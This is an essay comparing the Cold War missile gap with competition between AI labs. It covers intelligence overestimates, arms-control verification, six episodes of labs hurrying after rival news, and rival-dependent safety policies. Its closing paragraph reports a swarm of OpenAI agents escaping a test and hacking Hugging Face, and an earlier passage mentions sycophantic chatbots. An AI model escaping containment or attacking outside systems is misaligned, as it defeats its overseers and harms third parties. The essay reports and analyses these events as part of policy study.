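In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces this number to an earlier scare about bombers. The US Air Force had predicted about 500 Soviet bombers, partly because it assumed that the Soviets wanted enough to attack a long list of American targets. CIA economists then worked out from tail numbers that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but forecasters kept the assumption about Soviet aims and applied the figure of 500 to missiles.

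*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, contains the conclusions of the estimate that the agencies adopted in February 1960. The table compares that estimate with two later ones and with what analysts eventually established about the number of launchers.

| Date of estimate | 1961, main estimate | 1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
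|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The main forecast for 1961 was thus 35 to 50 times too high. The United States was ahead throughout.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception between states, argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and see more hostility and planning in a rival than is there. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, fit evidence to belief in this way in 1958. He pointed out that six Soviet test flights were far too few for the force intelligence agencies were predicting, and concluded that the CIA must be missing tests, when the simpler explanation was that the prediction was wrong.

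By August 1960 U.S. intelligence agencies had re-examined all their evidence and could not positively identify any operational Soviet launch site. They still forecast 200, 400 and 700 launchers for mid-1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, whose missile budget depended on the threat. The Army, which also competed with the Air Force for money, correctly objected that ignoring negative evidence led to overestimation.

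Even analysts with no budget to defend found low counts of Soviet missiles hard to accept. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan explained that a dozen missiles were too few for the surprise attack that everyone thought the Soviets wanted to be able to make. Analysts who accepted that number had to give up their belief about what the Soviets wanted.

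The comparison was also lopsided. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that officials had been comparing the missiles the Soviets *could* build with those the United States *planned* to build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

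Analysts learned the truth from several sources. In August 1960, the first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile force barely existed. But to prove that missiles were absent, analysts needed photographs showing none in the places where they might be. When they issued the new estimate on 21 September 1961, they believed they had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

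### What the correction changed

President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and soon after taking office he sped up production of submarine-launched Polaris missiles and doubled the capacity to make silo-based Minuteman missiles. Two days after the September estimate, Defence Secretary McNamara recommended a further expansion in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, from 122 intercontinental and Polaris missiles in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967.

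The new estimate had little chance to shape that plan. General Curtis LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, was already complaining that a draft from late August gave the armed services too few missiles. McNamara also based the plan on the forces the Soviets might have by 1967, which satellites could not photograph. He allowed for 400 to 1,100 missiles in hardened Soviet sites, though he acknowledged there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any.

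In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor reported that most of Kennedy's advisers thought the planned forces were larger than military need could justify, particularly given the recent intelligence. He also asked whether the build-up might provoke a Soviet one, and warned that the public had come to expect ever more missiles. Even so, the corrected intelligence probably helped McNamara resist the Air Force's demands. With 600 Minutemen already on order, he wanted 100 more in the next budget, while the Air Force wanted 600 more. The Air Force sought a total of 2,600 Minutemen for 1967, but the United States settled on 1,000.

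Two years later Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, compared three successive plans in a note published by the Office of the Historian.

| Plan | US missiles | Urgent Soviet targets | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | 1,987 | 1,225 | Striking Soviet forces in a controlled way |
| 1962, for 1968 | 2,163 | 848 | Limiting damage to the United States |
| 1963, for 1969 | 1,972 | 750 | Being certain of destroying enough of Soviet society to deter an attack |

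The 1961 total was 100 higher than in McNamara's September draft. The number of urgent targets fell by 39 per cent and the justification changed twice, but the number of missiles hardly changed. Kaysen suspected that the total was the smallest McNamara thought the armed services would accept.

Correcting a false alarm can slow a race even after budgets and organisations have grown up around it, but mainly by limiting new orders. Corrections had little effect on missiles already on order and none on the Manhattan Project, whose factories were nearly finished when the correction came. Nobody knows how many missiles the United States would have built if it had never believed in the missile gap, but it would certainly have built some because of other worries, including Berlin and the Soviet bomber force.

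### When accurate intelligence is dangerous

The evidence that calmed American fears also showed how vulnerable the Soviet Union was. In early September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Kaysen completed a study that recommended considering a different nuclear war plan, one that emphasized a first strike against Soviet long-range forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) describes him as a Harvard economist with considerable influence in the White House. Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that their weakness would become known.

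Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state won't sign an arms deal unless it can check that its rival is complying. But the inspections that would reassure it may also show where the rival's weapons are and how few it has, which makes an attack more tempting. If any monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also leave the monitored state vulnerable to attack, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to let each country fly over the other's territory. The flights would have revealed that the Soviets were bluffing about their strength and shown the Americans where to strike.

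Secrecy also made restraint harder to see. In Andrew Kydd's work on reassurance, a large enough concession is a costly signal that can win a rival's trust. Khrushchev came close to making one in January 1960, when he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million troops. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the Kennedy Library, Khrushchev had decided to spend less on the military and more on consumers, and covered up the resulting weakness with boasts. Those boasts hid much of the evidence of his restraint.

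In autumn 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric spoke publicly about American superiority, as The American Prospect (1994) recounts, and Khrushchev learned that Washington knew about its lead. Historians still disagree about how much this contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Accurate news of a large gap did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up, and in the longer run it built far more missiles. American analysts then made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they tended to forecast too few missiles because they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

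### Satellites and the SALT agreements

Eleven years after the missile gap was disproved, satellites had made counting launchers routine. An American estimate published by The Black Vault put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental launchers at 1,527 on 1 October 1972, including 120 at two named sites.

That ability made the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) possible. In May 1972 the two governments froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years and limited their defences against missiles. Each would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, rather than by sending inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything the agreements covered.

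Satellites largely avoided Coe and Vaynman's problem. They were already overhead, so signing an agreement revealed little more. By 1972 both countries also had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines at sea, and neither could destroy all of the other's missiles just by knowing how many there were. An accurate count could therefore reassure one side without endangering the other.

The agreements also gave each side a way to raise its suspicions with the other. In 1973 American analysts saw unfamiliar silos under construction and asked about them in a joint commission. Soviet officials answered that the silos were for controlling launches, and later evidence confirmed this. In 1960, with no such commission, the Air Force might have added hundreds of missiles to its forecast after seeing the same pictures.

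But the agreements limited only what satellites could count, and satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had already proposed keeping the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles while fitting 400 of them with several warheads each. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without breaking the freeze. A limit on the number of data centres would have a similar weakness, since labs could compete to get more out of each one.

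### How far the comparison holds for AI labs

Unlike missiles, AI models earn revenue, which gives a lab a reason to keep expanding even after it learns that a feared rival is behind, much as the war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project a new purpose. But a lab that has bought too many chips can use them to serve customers, so it has less need to invent a justification for training larger models.

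Labs also learn about each other and catch up much faster than the superpowers did, because they share suppliers and staff and anyone can test their products. A false belief about a released model is unlikely to last four years. Unreleased models are harder to assess. A lab guessing how far a rival's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones is closer to the position of American analysts in 1958, before satellites could count Soviet missiles, than in 1972, when they could.

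A lab that falls behind may lose money and staff, but its rival can't destroy it in a sudden attack. Coe and Vaynman's problem is therefore milder for labs, although an inspector able to confirm that a lab had stopped training might also learn methods worth stealing. Labs also face a different kind of risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that when states stockpile existing weapons, the main risks are war and waste, whereas a race for a new technology can cause a disaster during development. In that respect, AI development is closer to the race for the atomic bomb than to the missile gap, which is more useful as evidence about how organisations handle estimates.

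Some critics reject the arms-race comparison. Heather Roff argued in 2019 that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, so countries that invest in it are not having an arms race. Paul Scharre reached a similar conclusion in 2021, arguing that military spending on AI was too small to count as one, though he worried that competition would lead armed forces to use systems they hadn't tested properly. Both were writing mainly about states, and before the present contest between companies.

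In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised an objection that applies more directly to labs. They warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because developers who believe it may cut corners and refuse to cooperate. The missile gap partly supports this view. Politicians, generals and manufacturers repeated the claim that the Soviets were ahead, and by the time satellites disproved it, the United States had already ordered hundreds of missiles.

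## Cases in which news of a rival sped a lab up

Frontier labs haven't opened their archives, so what outsiders know about one lab's reaction to another comes from unnamed employees, leaked memos and the companies' own statements. Six episodes between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine. In each, a lab apparently moved faster after news of a rival, though the evidence that the news prompted the action is much stronger in some cases than in others.

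### The rumour behind ChatGPT

In autumn 2022, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Managers had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One person remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Reuters based this account on four people who knew about the events, and Daily Sabah republished the article in full as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

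Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but the journalist Karen Hao reports that it had no plans to release it soon. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company, then about 50 people, finished training Claude in summer 2022, and that Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had held back because it feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, by which time the race had started anyway. Amodei thinks the wait probably gave the world a few extra months and lost his company the lead in consumer AI.

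Anthropic did not explain this restraint publicly until later. Knowing about it might have calmed the rival, but in November 2022 the rival had heard only that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

Telling OpenAI the truth, that its rival had a finished chatbot and was not releasing it, might not have helped. It would have eased worry about an immediate launch but raised worry about a later one, because a company with a finished product can change its mind in a day. OpenAI would also have had no way to check the promise. Still, the rumour seems to have influenced Altman mainly because it suggested that a launch was close. Without that suggestion, OpenAI might have kept to March, and the public contest over chatbots would have begun three or four months later, about as much time as Amodei thinks the world gained from his own delay.

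The evidence on safety work is thin. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by the developer Simon Willison, many employees, including some in safety functions, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched. Staff who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days, so OpenAI misjudged its own product as badly as it misjudged Anthropic's plans. Safety staff who didn't know about the launch can't have influenced it much, but the passage doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any particular test.

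### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google had much better information than a rumour, since anyone could use ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), Google declared a "code red", a company-wide alarm that moves people and computing power onto one problem, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search engine. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

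Google took a few months to announce a rival to ChatGPT and about a year to build one that matched it on a series of benchmarks. During 2023 it merged its two AI divisions under Hassabis, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to full-time technical work. Its new Gemini model was matching ChatGPT on those benchmarks by December 2023, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*.

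Two embarrassments followed in 2024. Early in the year Gemini's image generator drew black Vikings and Nazis, and that spring Google's AI recommended glue as a pizza topping. Kahn and colleagues trace the first failure to an attempt to make toxic images less likely. Google had evidently not tested this safety measure well enough, but they don't say that it had shortened its tests to catch up.

### A launch the day before Google's conference

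OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Google's annual developer conference opened the next morning. Fortune (2024) called the launch "preemptive", and Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, thought it might have drawn some attention away from Google. If OpenAI did choose its date with Google in mind, it didn't need a leak, because Google announces the conference date well in advance.

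This episode has the best evidence of damage to safety work. OpenAI had recently adopted the Preparedness Framework, a protocol for testing whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. Three people told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, in the Sun Journal's reprint of the article.

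A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a milder account. The team had completed the evaluations in a single week, which was enough time, though the timing was "squeezed". Weeks earlier it had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that work could begin as soon as the model was ready. In April it had also agreed on a fallback with senior managers, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, apparently without changing the launch date.

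Other safety testing lasted far longer than a week. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o records that more than 100 outside testers worked on various versions of the model from early March, two months before the launch, to late June, about six weeks after it. OpenAI compressed the evaluation of the nearly final model for catastrophic risks. The staff who complained expected the model to pass, so the shortened evaluation probably added little danger in this case. They worried about what the company would do when a model might fail.

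Nobody in the Washington Post's account says why the leaders wanted to launch that week in May. They probably chose the eve of Google's biggest event of the year deliberately, but the date is the only evidence of a link. OpenAI may also have wanted the revenue, or may simply have finished the model.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Anyone could download it, so other labs could measure its abilities directly. The figure that alarmed investors, less than $6 million, was widely misread as R1's cost. It covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model and left out the experiments before that run.

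A week after R1's release, Altman called the model impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini. That launch was on the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, before R1 came out, when he said o3-mini would ship in about a couple of weeks. OpenAI may have moved something else forward. Kahn and colleagues mention that one of its earlier code reds concerned DeepSeek, but they don't say when it happened or what changed.

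Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same model, arguing in an essay that month that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the long-running fall in the price of AI, and that the United States should tighten its chip export controls. Late in 2024 he had already moved Anthropic researchers onto reasoning models, the same kind as DeepSeek's, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people quoted in Daily Sabah. A year later OpenAI put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. In both cases the trailing lab changed what it worked on, but it is unknown whether it also worked faster or less carefully.

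### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks, on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to stop for eight weeks.

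Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman sees a new competitor as a kind of pandemic, to be fought immediately and forcefully. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," Altman has said. A company that follows this rule will respond before it knows how serious a threat is, so it will sometimes respond to false alarms. Altman may find that acceptable. In the earlier two-lab example, too, wrongly trusting a rival hurt a lab more than wrongly suspecting one.

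Google attributed part of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Many people in the industry had thought that labs could gain little more from this stage, and there were rumours that OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had disappointed. OpenAI could also infer from Gemini 3, then, that a method it might have been giving up on still worked. Angenendt and Ganglmair's patent model predicts the same effect between closely related projects.

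OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and accounts conflict on whether the code red brought the launch forward. The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had planned it for later in the month and moved it up to 9 December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Other executives said that customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished it before Altman wrote the memo.

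These accounts disagree about whether OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2, but nobody claims that it built the model in response to Gemini 3. If the launch was originally planned for some time in December, OpenAI can have gained at most 20 days. The dates that 9to5Mac lists fit a hurried launch, since GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. But a short gap may also mean a smaller update. Simo had a reason to deny that the company had rushed, while The Verge relied on anonymous sources and the launch date it reported in advance, 9 December, was two days too early. It seems likely that OpenAI moved the date, though not by much.

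Whether the alarm was justified is also disputed. On the day of the launch, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared, and that the company expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). But he was speaking only ten days after the memo, and a chief executive is unlikely to dwell on lost customers in a television interview. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in early 2026, according to Apptopia data cited in Nolan's *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). Much of that fall may have come before Gemini 3, and a company's share can shrink while its number of users grows. Even so, Altman's fear of Google looks premature at worst, a much smaller error than the mistaken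 belief in a missile gap.

The code red's effect on safety depends on which danger is considered. The memo asked staff to make "better use of user signals", which means training ChatGPT on what people like, and to reach the top of rankings such as LMArena. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, warns that this could produce a chatbot that flatters its users and deepens some people's delusions. OpenAI had reason to know this risk, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Simo addressed such worries in advance, saying that GPT-5.2 was better on almost every measure of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The code red also delayed autonomous agents, and Schechner and colleagues describe it as a turn away from long-term projects such as artificial general intelligence. Someone who worried mainly about very powerful AI could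 have seen it as a brief slowdown.

### Two Millennium problems that nobody had solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, six of which were still open in summer 2026. On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of them. Altman later wrote that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

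OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company responded to the rumour. OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August, and the model was already doing far better at mathematics than earlier ones. On the day of the rumour, OpenAI began trying it on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Nearly 100 agents running on the model first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 produced the proof. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

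The rumour was wrong. It came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which was a major result but not a Millennium problem, let alone two. OpenAI found this out only after it had raced for several days and finished its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement and to acknowledge that they had been first.

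OpenAI would probably have tried the problem even without the rumour. It cites its model's improvement as a second reason for the effort, and a lab with such a model would be unlikely to leave the best-known problems in mathematics alone for long. The rumour seems to have determined the week of the attempt and perhaps its scale. It may also have made the problem look more worth attacking to the researchers, since others had apparently solved it.

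Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI already had a team working on Navier–Stokes but concentrated on outside forces, an approach few others were pursuing, only after news of his work reached the company. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. According to Buckmaster's statement, as reported in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, when he asked whether the model had seen their private sessions, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said no but would not say whether user data had gone into its training. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

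OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up their data. It also says that it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, including those that allow an outside force, and that the two Euler results differ because its own involves no force. But OpenAI concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Outsiders can compare the proofs but can't check what the model learned from, because only OpenAI has those records.

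The only evidence about safety is OpenAI's own statement that it applied the same monitoring and isolation as in all its tests of frontier models. A proof about fluids is not dangerous in itself, but running 10,000 agents on an unreleased model still in training might be. OpenAI began doing this within days of the start of that training, because of something its staff had heard.

### The six cases compared

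| Case | News and its accuracy | Response time | Action | Effect on safety work | Strength of sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2022 | Rumour of an Anthropic chatbot; right that it existed, wrong that a launch was near | About two weeks | Launched ChatGPT three to four months before a date it had considered | Some safety staff didn't know of the launch | Fairly strong: four unnamed people |
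| Google, from late 2022 | ChatGPT's success; accurate | Months to announce a chatbot, a year to match ChatGPT | Code red, merged divisions, Gemini | Faulty products in 2024; cause unclear | Strong on the alarm, weak on safety |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Date of Google's conference; accurate | Unknown | Launched GPT-4o the day before | Catastrophic-risk tests squeezed into a week | Strong on the testing, weak on the link to Google |
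| OpenAI, January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1; accurate on ability, widely misread on cost | One week | Altman promised earlier releases; o3-mini came out on schedule | Unknown | Strong on the promise, weak on what changed |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Gemini 3; accurate on ability, possibly exaggerated on lost users | 13 days to the memo, 23 to the launch | Moved staff to ChatGPT; may have launched GPT-5.2 up to 20 days early | Disputed | Strong on the memo, conflicting on the date |
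| OpenAI, September 2026 | Rumour of two solved problems; false | Same day | Ran thousands of agents on an unreleased model | Normal safeguards, by OpenAI's account | Strong on the motive, disputed on the method |

OpenAI acted fastest and most decisively on its least reliable information. One explanation is that when a rival's work is rumoured but still unfinished or unpublished, a lab has time to release something first. In November 2022 OpenAI could still beat Anthropic to the market, but once Google had launched Gemini 3, OpenAI could only respond. A false rumour about an upcoming launch may therefore be more dangerous than a false one about a product already on sale.

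None of the six cases in the table firmly establishes that news of a rival made a lab hurry and that the hurry weakened its precautions. The clearest evidence of rushed safety work comes from GPT-4o, where the link to a rival is weakest. In the two cases where people inside OpenAI tied the decision directly to news of a rival, the ChatGPT launch and the Navier–Stokes effort, there is little evidence about what happened to safety work.

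### The news that nobody reacted to

All six cases made the news because something happened. When a lab hears about a rival and carries on as before, there is no memo to leak and nothing for journalists to report. This selection bias can make news of rivals seem far more likely to speed labs up than it is. Suppose a lab gets 100 important pieces of news about its rivals in a year and speeds up after five of them. If journalists report all five, and only one of the 95 occasions when nothing changed, then the lab will have sped up in five of the six published cases, or 83 per cent, although the true rate was 5 per cent.

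A rough count for OpenAI supports this. In Epoch AI's scores from the start of 2025 to mid-August 2026, Anthropic and Google beat their own previous records 15 times between them. Accounts of the December memo link a code red to one of those launches, Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps to a second, since Kahn and colleagues mention an earlier alarm over an unspecified version of Claude. OpenAI may have had other code reds that never leaked, and it surely made many smaller adjustments, but most launches by its two closest rivals seem to have passed without a public sign of alarm. That fits the earlier finding that launches by different labs fell close together about as often as they would by chance, but not the impression of Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the ranking site Arena and told Reuters that people bet on OpenAI following every Anthropic release, and vice versa.

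Five of the six cases also concern OpenAI. It may react to rivals more than other labs do, or it may just have more former employees who talk to reporters. Reporters also have more reason to investigate successful products. Reuters had a reason to reconstruct the two weeks before ChatGPT because the product changed the industry, and few people would have cared why OpenAI rushed out a chatbot that failed. Selection may also partly explain the pattern of fast reactions to bad information, since a lab that hurries because of a false rumour makes a better story than a lab that hurries because of a true one.

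A fairer study would list every major launch and rumour that reached a lab over a year or two, including those that changed nothing. It would also need the lab's earlier plans, to judge whether the news sped the lab up. Dates that OpenAI had previously planned or considered are public for three of the six cases. It launched ChatGPT three or four months before the date it had considered, GPT-5.2 at most 20 days early, and o3-mini when Altman had said it would.

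## Cases in which labs held back, and rules that depend on rivals

Frontier labs publish safety policies that describe how they will test their models and what protection the more dangerous ones need. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of that protection depend on what rivals do. Under such rules, a lab's mistaken belief about a rival can change its safeguards even if no chief executive tells staff to hurry.

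### When OpenAI may loosen its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. When introducing the framework, the company said that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

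OpenAI therefore has to know what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. OpenAI can test a released model's abilities and probe its filters, but it can't see how the rival monitors accounts or guards the model against theft. OpenAI's own leaders make these judgements, and if they underrate a rival's safeguards, they may loosen OpenAI's without good reason. A lack of evidence does no harm under this rule, because OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are if its leaders miss a careless release.

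Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The obvious fear is that labs will keep lowering their safeguards, each citing the other. The promise to stay above the rival should prevent this, but only if labs judge each other accurately. Suppose two labs both follow the rule and rate safeguards out of ten, with lab A at 8 and lab B at 6. If A judges B correctly, it can drop to 6.5, and B then has no grounds to lower its safeguards because A is still more careful. Now suppose each underrates the other by two points. A thinks B is at 4 and drops to 4.5. B thinks A is at 2.5 and drops to 3. A then drops to 1.5. The condition about overall risk ought to stop them sooner, but they would be judging that risk with the same faulty information.

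### When Anthropic must delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level of danger, though it had always reserved the right to change the policy. That month it replaced the pledge with a more flexible system, mainly because of what GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a collective action problem, in which a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

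The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Its commitments about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

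If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their level of protection. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but it doesn't necessarily have to delay.

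The first of these commitments resembles the leader's position in Armstrong and colleagues' race, where a large lead lets the leader be cautious. The second resembles the assurance game, in which a lab holds back if the others do. Neither commitment requires a delay in the case that worries people most, a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover.

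A false alarm weakens both duties to delay, because the first lapses if a rival seems close and the second if a rival seems careless. Missing evidence has the same effect, because Anthropic needs proof before these duties bind it, whereas OpenAI needs proof before it loosens its safeguards. The proof is hard to get. American analysts in 1961 needed photographs of empty ground to show that Soviet missiles weren't there, and Anthropic would need equally convincing evidence about models that its rivals haven't released. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

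| Rule | What the lab has to know | Effect of overrating the threat from rivals | Effect of having no good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival's careless release | The rival's capabilities and safeguards | May loosen its safeguards | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic: a clear lead | That no rival will soon have a comparable model | Duty to delay lapses | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | That every relevant rival has contained the risk | Duty to match them lapses | No duty to match them |
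| Anthropic: a better safeguard | That a rival has one, and what it would cost to copy | May overlook the improvement | No duty to copy it |

Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally approve its risk reports. If this argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report too. Where the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. A competitor could then correct an exaggerated account of its own progress, though Anthropic may remove sensitive passages from the published version.

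Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is tied more loosely to what rivals do. In its 2025 versions, Google argued that its measures would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones. This is more an argument for common standards than a rule about when Google would change course, so it does not specify what Google would need to know about a rival, or whether a mistake about one would push Google toward racing or restraint.

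### Does it help if one lab holds back?

The defence of rules like these is that one lab's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that Hassabis had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

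How strong this defence is depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm's technology, so a lab that stops while a rival is determined to keep racing makes nobody safer. In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where both teams' choices affect the danger, a careful lab removes its own share of the risk whatever the other does. Real accidents can also result from one lab's choices. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No other lab had to be reckless for that to happen, and more care at OpenAI alone might have prevented it.

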